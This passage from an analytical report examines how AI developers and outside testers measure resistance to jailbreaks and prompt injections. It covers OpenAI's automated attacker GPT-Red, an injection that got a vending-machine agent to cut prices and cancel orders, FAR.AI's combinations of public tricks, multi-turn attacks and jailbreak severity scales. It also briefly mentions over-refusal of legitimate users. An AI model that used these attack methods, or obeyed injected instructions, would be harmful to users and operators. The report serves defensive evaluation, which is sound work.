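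GPT-Red also did better than human red-teamers. In a copy of a 2025 competition on indirect injections, it found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people. The two did not compete on equal terms, because part of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts, and GPT-Red did better still.

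The human score also appears to be an average over the attacks people wrote, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a task as broken if any contestant succeeded. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still think of situations and kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

The most realistic test targeted Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It pretended to be a trusted administrator and got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI told the machine's makers, who were still testing new safeguards when OpenAI published the result. A red team can evidently find a weakness faster than a system's owners can fix it, even when the owners have full details.

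### Why 0.05 per cent and 23 per cent can both be right

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. It also told MIT Technology Review that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90 per cent of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23 per cent on GPT-5.6. The success rate of those attacks on GPT-5.6 could therefore be several hundred times the 0.05 per cent reported for direct injections.

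The two rates differ mainly because OpenAI counted different attacks. The 0.05 per cent is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including early drafts that had little chance of working. The 23 per cent covers only attacks that OpenAI selected for their strength. Suppose GPT-Red makes 10,000 attempts on a model and five succeed, a rate of 0.05 per cent. Researchers then try the 100 attacks that did best against older models on the same model, and 20 succeed, a rate of 20 per cent. Both rates are correct, but a developer can use only the second to judge how dangerous a good attack is once people start to copy it.

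In the GPT-Red paper, Wallace and colleagues similarly ranked attacks by their success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back some sets of tasks and left all software work by agents out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the attacks in these tests. The results are encouraging because the model had never trained on such attacks, but in the worst category nearly half of them may still have worked.

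The 0.05 per cent rate also covers only direct injections. The comparable rate for indirect injections, the main danger to someone using a browser agent, was 3.77 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that at this rate many attacks would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. The next table shows the chance of at least one success, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to work.

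| Model and kind of injection | Success per attempt | At least one success in 50 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect | 3.77% | 85% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect | 0.21% | 10% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | 0.05% | 2.5% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct | 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% |

Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks are much easier to attack than others. An attacker may fail every time on a well-protected task but succeed quickly on a weak one. The table still shows why the 18-fold reduction from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is valuable but doesn't end the problem. If an attacker sent an email of average quality to 10,000 people whose agents read it, about 377 agents would obey at Sol's rate and 21 at Astra's.

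Most of these tests attacked the model alone. A deployed product has other protections, such as monitoring and requests for confirmation, so its real failure rate should be lower. But OpenAI measured these rates with the same attacker it had used for training, and a different style of attack might succeed more often.

The Decoder compares the 3.8 per cent rate with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Such comparisons are reliable only if both models faced the same attacker, tasks and number of attempts. A company that tests only with its own attacker can track its progress, but it can't show that its model is safer than a competitor's.

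### Why jailbreak resistance did not improve at first

GPT-5.6 improved much less against jailbreaks. According to the system card, OpenAI tested the model without its classifiers, using automated attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5 did. In separate biology tests, the share of safe responses to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8 to 94.3 per cent.

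The whole system did improve against the jailbreak that OpenAI studied most closely, a universal jailbreak that was the best found in its 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search. The jailbreak hardly affected the model's skills. With blocking off, Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. With blocking on, an attacker using the jailbreak could still solve 10.0 per cent. After OpenAI added further protections, this fell to zero.

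That result shows a complete repair of one attack. OpenAI does not report a second search of the same size against the repaired system, which would have shown how much harder the next jailbreak was to find. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, although OpenAI kept improving the system in response, and the institute expects more testing to reveal similar ones. A regression test should show zero per cent on a repaired attack, but that figure is weak evidence about the attacks that remain.

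Besides continuing the automated search after release, OpenAI promised to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreak that people report. Four weeks later, it released updated versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for that update, again found jailbreak resistance comparable to that of recent models. The known injections through connected apps never succeeded against the updated Sol, but they hadn't succeeded against GPT-5.5 Instant at its launch either, so that test could no longer show an improvement.

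The difference may be because OpenAI had used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, mainly for prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that develop over several turns, and attacks that use images. The training program also rejected jailbreaks that didn't look like plausible conversations. This makes the attacks more realistic, but it would also make GPT-Red less likely to try strings of meaningless characters.

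To protect GPT-5.6 against jailbreaks, OpenAI worked mainly on the classifiers and other protections around the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, says the company then invested more in the model itself. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of Astra's advantage in such comparisons may come from the choice of test. In another set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI used prompts that attackers such as GPT-Red had written to defeat earlier models, and it says lower scores for those models are therefore expected. The advantage is more convincing because half of those prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, and because Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive, multi-turn attackers that differed considerably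 from those used in training.

So far, models have mostly become more resistant to the kinds of attack they were trained against. OpenAI's models became more resistant to prompt injection when it trained them on automated prompt injections, and more resistant to jailbreaks later, when it put more effort into training against those. Within each kind of attack, some of the protection carried over to new tasks and new attackers. Khan and P found the same pattern in a much smaller model.

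This conclusion rests on only two recent models, and the tests for the two kinds of attack are very different. The jailbreak test that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't improve on counts a model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. A model could become better at resisting the average jailbreak and still show no improvement on this test. OpenAI treats those results as a rough indication and says it is still changing the test.

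### Separating the attacks from other improvements

Greater capability is unlikely to explain the whole gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. The two differ in far more than training against GPT-Red, and a more capable model might be better at recognising a trick without special training. But GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 and no better at resisting jailbreaks. Terra, a cheaper and less capable model in the GPT-5.6 family, let through only 5.4 per cent of known injections in search results and other tools, while Sol let through 9.0 per cent.

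A bigger problem is that the sources disagree about when OpenAI began using GPT-Red in training. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had used early versions in training every major model since GPT-5.3, but Wallace and colleagues date this to GPT-5.2. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the success rate of known attacks through connected apps fell from 35.1 to 2.9 per cent, OpenAI's largest gain on that test. Automated attacks may have caused that gain if GPT-Red was already used in training GPT-5.2; otherwise, OpenAI achieved it by other means.

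Attacks written by people provide a partial check on results from OpenAI's own attacker. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, though the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. It also showed improved resistance to a public collection of attacks from an online game in which people try to get a model to reveal a password. But both sets of attacks were fixed, so they don't test resistance to people who adapt their attacks.

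Even if GPT-Red caused all the improvement, that wouldn't show that continuous red-teaming is better than one-off hardening. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, and then released GPT-5.6. For users, this is very thorough hardening before launch, which OpenAI repeats for each new model. An attack that GPT-Red finds the day after a release can still work until the next release, unless OpenAI retrains the model before then, as it did for Atlas, or changes a classifier.

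A direct test would need three copies of the same model. OpenAI could train the first on a fixed collection of old attacks and the second on new attacks from GPT-Red, using equal amounts of computing. It could train the third like the second, then retrain it every few weeks after release. An outside team without access to GPT-Red would then attack all three. OpenAI could run this test at a smaller scale, and its experiment with fixed attackers already came close to comparing the first two copies.

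### What the work costs

Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest published safety training run. A developer that trained a new attacker of this size for every release would roughly double the computing it uses for reinforcement learning. It could save money by using the same attacker for several models, but the attacker might fall behind the newer ones.

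OpenAI's researchers told MIT Technology Review that they had worked on GPT-Red for more than a year, and that anyone who copied the idea would struggle to match it without similar resources. They meant to reassure people worried about criminals copying it, but the point applies equally to smaller AI companies. Those companies may have to rely on cheaper methods, such as retraining a guard classifier, or on attacks that larger developers agree to share.

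OpenAI still uses human red-teamers alongside its automated attacker, GPT-Red. It sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and asks it to find all the variations, and Peng and colleagues divided the work the same way. People are particularly useful for attacks that unfold over a long conversation, where GPT-Red is weak. OpenAI also keeps a rapid-response team available at all hours for new findings, an expense that continues for as long as the model is in use.

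False refusals are the hardest drawback to judge. OpenAI says training against GPT-Red didn't affect the model's normal abilities and that the company also tested for unnecessary refusals, but its announcement gives no figures for either. For biology, the GPT-5.6 system card reports that the model answered 98.9 per cent of harmless advanced questions, up from 91.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Stronger resistance to attack therefore doesn't have to make a model refuse more, although GPT-5.6 also became slightly less safe on dangerous biology requests.

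OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but admits that they also obstruct legitimate users. Users can retry blocked requests on a less capable model. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct legitimate users, including security professionals, more at launch than it ultimately wants. Security researchers who need the blocked abilities can apply for special access, but they must verify their identity and wait for approval, while attackers may already be using another model.

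## What independent testers measure

OpenAI measured much of its progress with attackers it had built itself, so tests by outsiders are a useful check. The simplest test is whether anyone can break the system, and someone nearly always can. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The time needed to break a system ranged from minutes to most of a working day.

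The time or money an attack takes is more informative because it affects how many people will bother. Many pupils will get an essay out of the tutoring assistant if it takes five minutes, but if it takes seven hours, nearly all of them would be better off writing it themselves. The safety case that Clymer and co-authors describe needs this kind of number to estimate how many would-be attackers give up.

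### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long an expert red-teamer needs to find a universal jailbreak. In May 2024, jailbreaking chatbots took very little time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, four leading chatbots gave harmful responses in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when testers tried the same basic attacks five times in a row.

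AISI later compared two models from leading developers, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. Jailbreaking the first took testers 10 minutes, because a public attack still worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new attack. The stronger safeguards made a jailbreak much harder to find, but the two attacks worked about equally well once found.

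Protection also varied within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. AISI often needed only hours against GPT-5.6 Sol as well.

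The seven-hour and six-hour figures don't show a decline, because the first is for biology and the second for hacking, and the testers may have had different access to the two systems. Davies said that his team came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so a model that holds out for six hours in 2026 may be stronger than one that held out for seven in 2025.

Automation makes hours of expert work harder to interpret. In February 2026 AISI announced a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using its own algorithm to send thousands of automated questions to a model that had refused to help. When a program carries out most of an attack, the cost of computing and queries may matter more than the expert's time. Davies called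 time a "pretty rough metric".

A jailbreak that takes the same six hours can also give an attacker more capability as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December 2026 AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weaknesses. The model took control in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the test did not measure how long a jailbreak takes. But a jailbreak that unlocks this ability would be much more useful to a criminal than a jailbreak of an older model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the same test every time.

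### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures cost in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested how well hosted models resist combinations of simple, mostly public tricks. Their test worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 67 techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because developers tend to block well-known texts.
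2. They combined the techniques. Every attack has a core strategy that carries the harmful request, and it may add others, such as a false claim of authority, an encoding of the text or a fixed follow-up message. More than 100 million combinations are possible.
3. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.
4. They tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. If it worked on at least half the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, on the full set of 72.
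5. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the full set in at least one area.

The table gives the results from July 2026. The cost is what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend on average to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
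|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

For hacking alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost for Grok at $24.

These prices apply to an attacker who chooses combinations blindly. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 77 per cent were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46 per cent for Gemini, so someone with similar experience would probably need only a few attempts. An attacker without FAR.AI's tools would have to build similar ones first. The dollar figures are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would pay.

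The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. When the researchers checked their automatic scoring against human judgement, it had missed 23.6 per cent of real successes and counted 2.3 per cent of failures as successes. If these errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 85 per cent of requests would score only about 65 per cent and would not count as universal. But the researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some of the jailbreaks may have produced advice that doesn't work.

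### What it means to find nothing

The $14,200 figure for each of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's testing is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists. It is not the amount FAR.AI spent on each model.

If 0.3 per cent of all combinations worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one working combination about 95 per cent of the time. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the true share is below 0.3 per cent, which means a random search would take many attempts to find one. But 0.3 per cent of 100 million is 300,000, so a great many working combinations could still exist.

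Timm and colleagues also left the most dangerous attacks out of the test, because running them on every model and request would have cost too much. These attacks, which include AISI's automated program, revise themselves in response to the model's answers. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks like these to beat most of the defences they tested.

GPT-5.5 also yielded no universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's test, but AISI found one after six hours. The same happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, for which AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. A clean result in FAR.AI's test means that a person who combines public tricks without much skill will probably fail. This is valuable because such people far outnumber expert teams, but it is weak evidence of how long the model would withstand an expert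 team.

FAR.AI has turned the test into a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. Version 1.0 requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date protections so that no known or easily found attack of these kinds reliably gets dangerous help with hacking or weapons of mass destruction. FAR.AI considers this a low bar because other companies already use the necessary defences in their products, including filters that can decode disguised text and monitors that check the model's private reasoning or internal activity.

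A government could reasonably refuse to buy a model that fails, since its developer has neglected available protections. Passing is weaker evidence about a model's security than failing, as with any test built from known attacks. FAR.AI has held back some of its attacks and plans to revise the standard as attackers' methods change.

### Attacks that take several messages

Except for the fixed follow-ups, each FAR.AI attack is one prepared message. A real attacker can also respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Conley and Chang (2026) compared the two approaches on 15 closed models in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and made a total of 6,986 attacks in longer conversations across all the models.

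The single messages succeeded 2.19 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, and the longer attacks succeeded 11.16 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4 the rates were 2.74 and 24.68 per cent, and for Gemini 3 Pro they were 18.10 and 73.35 per cent. Claude and GPT-5.4 had similar rates on the single messages, but the longer attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4, a difference that the first test alone does not show.

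All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks spread over several messages better than single-message attacks, and Nova Lite's failure rate was almost 35 percentage points lower in the longer test. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest failure rate of any model in that test, at 7.89 per cent. These differences may be partly because the two tests used different attacks, not just different numbers of messages. Neither score predicts the other well, so a developer should run both tests.

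Cisco tested the models without the filters and system instructions that a finished product would have. Its results are therefore a better guide to the trained model than to the safety of a whole service. AISI and FAR.AI, by contrast, also tested against the protections that developers had put around their models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* quotes Chang as saying that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in customers believing that models need extra protection.

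### How small success rates add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, an attacker's chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

This is one minus the chance that every attempt fails.

It is often wrong to assume that attack attempts are independent of each other. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results of a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used strong prompt injections and up to 100 attempts. The table compares these results with what the formula predicts from the first attempt.

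| Attempts | Measured success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The prediction is fairly close for ten attempts but far too high for 100. To match the measured results, each attempt after the tenth would have to succeed only about 0.65 per cent of the time, roughly a seventh of the first attempt's rate. This is probably because attacks on the easiest tasks succeed early, so later attempts are mostly against the hard ones.

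Suppose, as an extreme example, that an agent does 100 kinds of task, and that each attack succeeds half the time on ten of them and never on the other 90. The average success rate is 5 per cent per attempt, so the formula predicts that an attacker will get through on 40 per cent of the tasks within ten attempts and on almost all of them within 100. In fact the attacker can get through on at most ten. If the agent's owner could identify those ten and require a person's approval for them, the attacks would stop working.

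The formula can also underestimate the success rate, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a test using attacks from a 2025 competition. Depending on the model, between 20 and 60 per cent of the attacks succeeded with one query, and nearly all succeeded within ten. Starting from 20 per cent, the formula gives only 89 per cent after ten queries. It is safer to measure success at several numbers of attempts than to calculate it from a single measurement.

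Gray Swan (2026) took this kind of measurement for its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which launched on 1 December and publicly compares models. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, and the one for indirect prompt injection measures how often an attacker gets through within 15 attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the 15 attacks are all different.

iAfrica reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest failure rate, 2.3 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5 per cent, with Anthropic's models close behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in 64.7 per cent of cases, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, 94.3 per cent. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally strong, these rates would correspond to about 0.16 per cent per attack for Argon and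 17 per cent for Nemotron. Single-attack rates would greatly understate the risk of running an agent on Nemotron for long.

Argon's 2.3 per cent doesn't show what would happen after 150 attacks. The formula gives 21 per cent, but the true figure could be lower if most situations are safe, or higher if attackers adapt. Readers also can't compare Argon's result with the 33.6 per cent for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts, because the tests may have used different attacks and tasks.

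Gray Swan does private evaluations for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, so it has some conflicts of interest. It says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Its unflattering result for Nvidia's model is some evidence that the partnership didn't distort the scores.

### Whether anyone tests the same model again

Almost all of these results come from a single round of testing. Testers would have to retest the same deployed model month after month to learn whether its defences decay or its developer maintains them. Nobody appears to have published such a series of tests for a current model.

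Several projects come close to tracking one model's resistance to attack over time. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* describes continuous attacks on models in use, but lists only 43 scans across 22 models, about two per model. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has monthly results, but each line in its trend chart follows a company's highest-scoring model that month, so the line can rise because the company released a new model, even if the old one became easier to attack. Conley and Chang call their work a snapshot.

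Governments have sometimes tested a product again after its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation studied ChatGPT Agent before launch and later attacked the released version. Its testers found two new security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. This is a good example of continuous red-teaming, and it found a problem that testing before launch had missed, though the testers were searching for flaws rather than repeating a measurement.

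OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI reported the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A second attempt on that version could have shown whether the next jailbreak took more or less time than the first.

A useful series would need two kinds of test each month. Regression tests would rerun old attacks, and FAR.AI's automated method would suit them well. The second kind would give new attackers a fixed number of hours, to show whether the system is becoming harder to break in general. If the old attacks stopped working but new ones took no longer to find, the developer would be fixing individual attacks without improving the defence as a whole. If the developer changed nothing and attackers needed less time each month, this would show how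 quickly one-off hardening loses its value.

### Why some companies do better

Anthropic and OpenAI both invest heavily in continuous red-teaming, but the gap between $58 and more than $14,200 does not necessarily show that it works. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results both to more than a year of testing and improvement and to layered defences, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. An extra layer can stop attacks even if nobody updates it after release.

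AISI similarly attributes most of the differences in how well models resist attack to the effort and money companies put into building, testing and deploying defences. It found little connection with general ability, since scores on a difficult science test explained less than 10 per cent of the variation. This is good evidence that effort matters, but a company can make that effort before release, after it or both.

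Companies also change several things at once. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, made its safeguards better at connecting separate conversations, and applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky. Even a single setting can have a large effect without any red-teaming. When Cisco turned on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of longer attacks fell from 88 to 43 per cent.

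Some of the gap may also come from companies' different attitudes to false refusals. Timm and colleagues built their leaderboard entirely from harmful requests, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would have scored perfectly in that area. A company that is less willing than OpenAI to obstruct legitimate users will probably look worse in such a test, however often it searches for attacks.

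Comparing versions from the same company removes only some of these differences. The red-teamer's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while in the other four areas the number for Grok 4.5 was similar or higher. This suggests the company worked specifically on biology, which it may have done before release or in response to attacks on the older model. To tell which, testers would need to know what the company changed and when.

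## Sharing attack reports between companies

An outsider's report of a jailbreak leads to a fix only if it reaches someone who can make one. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The US government learned of their report, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model worldwide three days after its release. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure severity.

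### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

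On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware reported that the ban covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its guide to the directive, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

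Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The 19 days are a poor measure of how long such a repair takes, because they also include negotiations with the government.

Anthropic acknowledges that the fix, a new classifier, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no figure. Techzine reported that the researchers had disguised a security test as ordinary code repair. That would explain the increase, since a classifier that blocks this disguise will also block some genuine requests to fix code. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and had made the margin larger than in any earlier launch.

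Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached the abilities that make the underlying model dangerous. It also reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

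Officials cited national security, and they evidently thought the jailbreak serious enough to justify cutting off foreign users at once. A reasonable argument for their view is that Fable 5 has Mythos 5's hacking abilities behind its safeguards, so a method that gets past the classifiers on an easy task might, with more work, get past them on a hard one. Anthropic's tests show that Amazon's examples required no special ability, but they do not show that the method could never unlock any. Techzine, which admitted it knew few of the details, also judged the jailbreak minor and the American response excessive. Anthropic has the stronger case on the published evidence, but it chose and ran the tests itself.

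### Grading a jailbreak

In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points and adds the scores:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
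- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

The assessor can raise the resulting level but not lower it. The assessor might raise it because the developer has no quick fix or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

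Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak would have been serious if it got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that led to the same behavior today would be CJS-0.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would also rate at or near zero. The rule is therefore convenient for Anthropic, which wrote it after the dispute. Techzine suspected Anthropic of trying to write the rules for the whole industry and noted that OpenAI was not among the named partners. Still, the rule is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, since an attack that gives criminals nothing new can wait.

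It works less well as a guide to whether a developer should repair a jailbreak at all. If two companies offer equally capable models with weak safeguards, each could argue that its own jailbreaks add nothing because an attacker can get the same help from the other. By that reasoning, neither would have to repair anything.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by six large AI developers, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Like Anthropic's scale, it covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then. The framework scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four dimensions. The first two measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood.

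Suppose a testing team finds a jailbreak that disguises requests as coursework. The jailbroken model finds software flaws that ordinary tools miss and writes malware, though not quite as well as it would with no safeguards. A skilled user has to guide the model through most of the steps. The team had special access and spent a lot of money finding the jailbreak.

| Dimension | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Score for the coursework jailbreak |
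|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | About as capable as a model with no safeguards | 2 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of hacking | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it to run an automated attack | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 0 |

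The total is 6. Suppose the developer has two more reports. The second jailbreak also has a capability gain of 2 but works for fewer tasks (1), and any novice can look it up and use it (3 and 3), for a total of 9. The third has no capability gain (0) but otherwise scores the same as the second, for a total of 7. The developer should repair the second jailbreak first and the coursework jailbreak next. The third comes last despite its higher total, because the Forum leaves jailbreaks with no capability gain to a company's ordinary procedures.

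The order can change quickly. If somebody publishes the coursework jailbreak with a program that automates the steering, its last two scores rise to 3 and its total to 11, which puts it first. A developer that expects a leak might therefore fix the weakness early.

Risk depends on harm times likelihood, so adding the scores makes sense only if each extra point multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor. If each point tripled the risk, the second jailbreak would be 27 times as risky as the unpublished coursework one. If a step from 2 to 3 in capability gain raises the risk far more than the same step in ease of discovery, the totals can rank two jailbreaks in the wrong order.

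The harm also depends on where a company uses the model. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft thinks companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether an attacker gained access to data, and not by the technique alone. The same jailbreak could be harmless in a chatbot and serious in an agent that can open customer records, so a developer's rating can't replace an assessment by the company using the model.

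Some bug bounty programmes already score jailbreaks every day. 0DIN, for example, uses its own Jailbreak Evaluation Framework to sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month. A common scale would help mainly by letting two companies, or a company and a government, discuss the same report without first arguing about what "critical" means.

### What companies already exchange

The main working arrangement is a private, voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and whole repositories of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to prepare test data and guidance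 on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine uses the agreement permits for shared information, all concerned with safety or security. A member may use a rival's jailbreak report to generate training data that closes a known gap, or to test its own safeguards, but not to improve its products in general.

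The Forum distinguishes this voluntary, two-way sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. It warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to incident-reporting duties. The Fable 5 case makes this worry more concrete by showing companies that a jailbreak report can lead to a product being suspended. But a government that learns only what companies volunteer may hear about a serious jailbreak too late. Anthropic has since promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to hand over its new safeguards for independent testing.

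Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum in June. Anthropic does not say whether Amazon's report went through the Forum's channel.

### What outsiders can report

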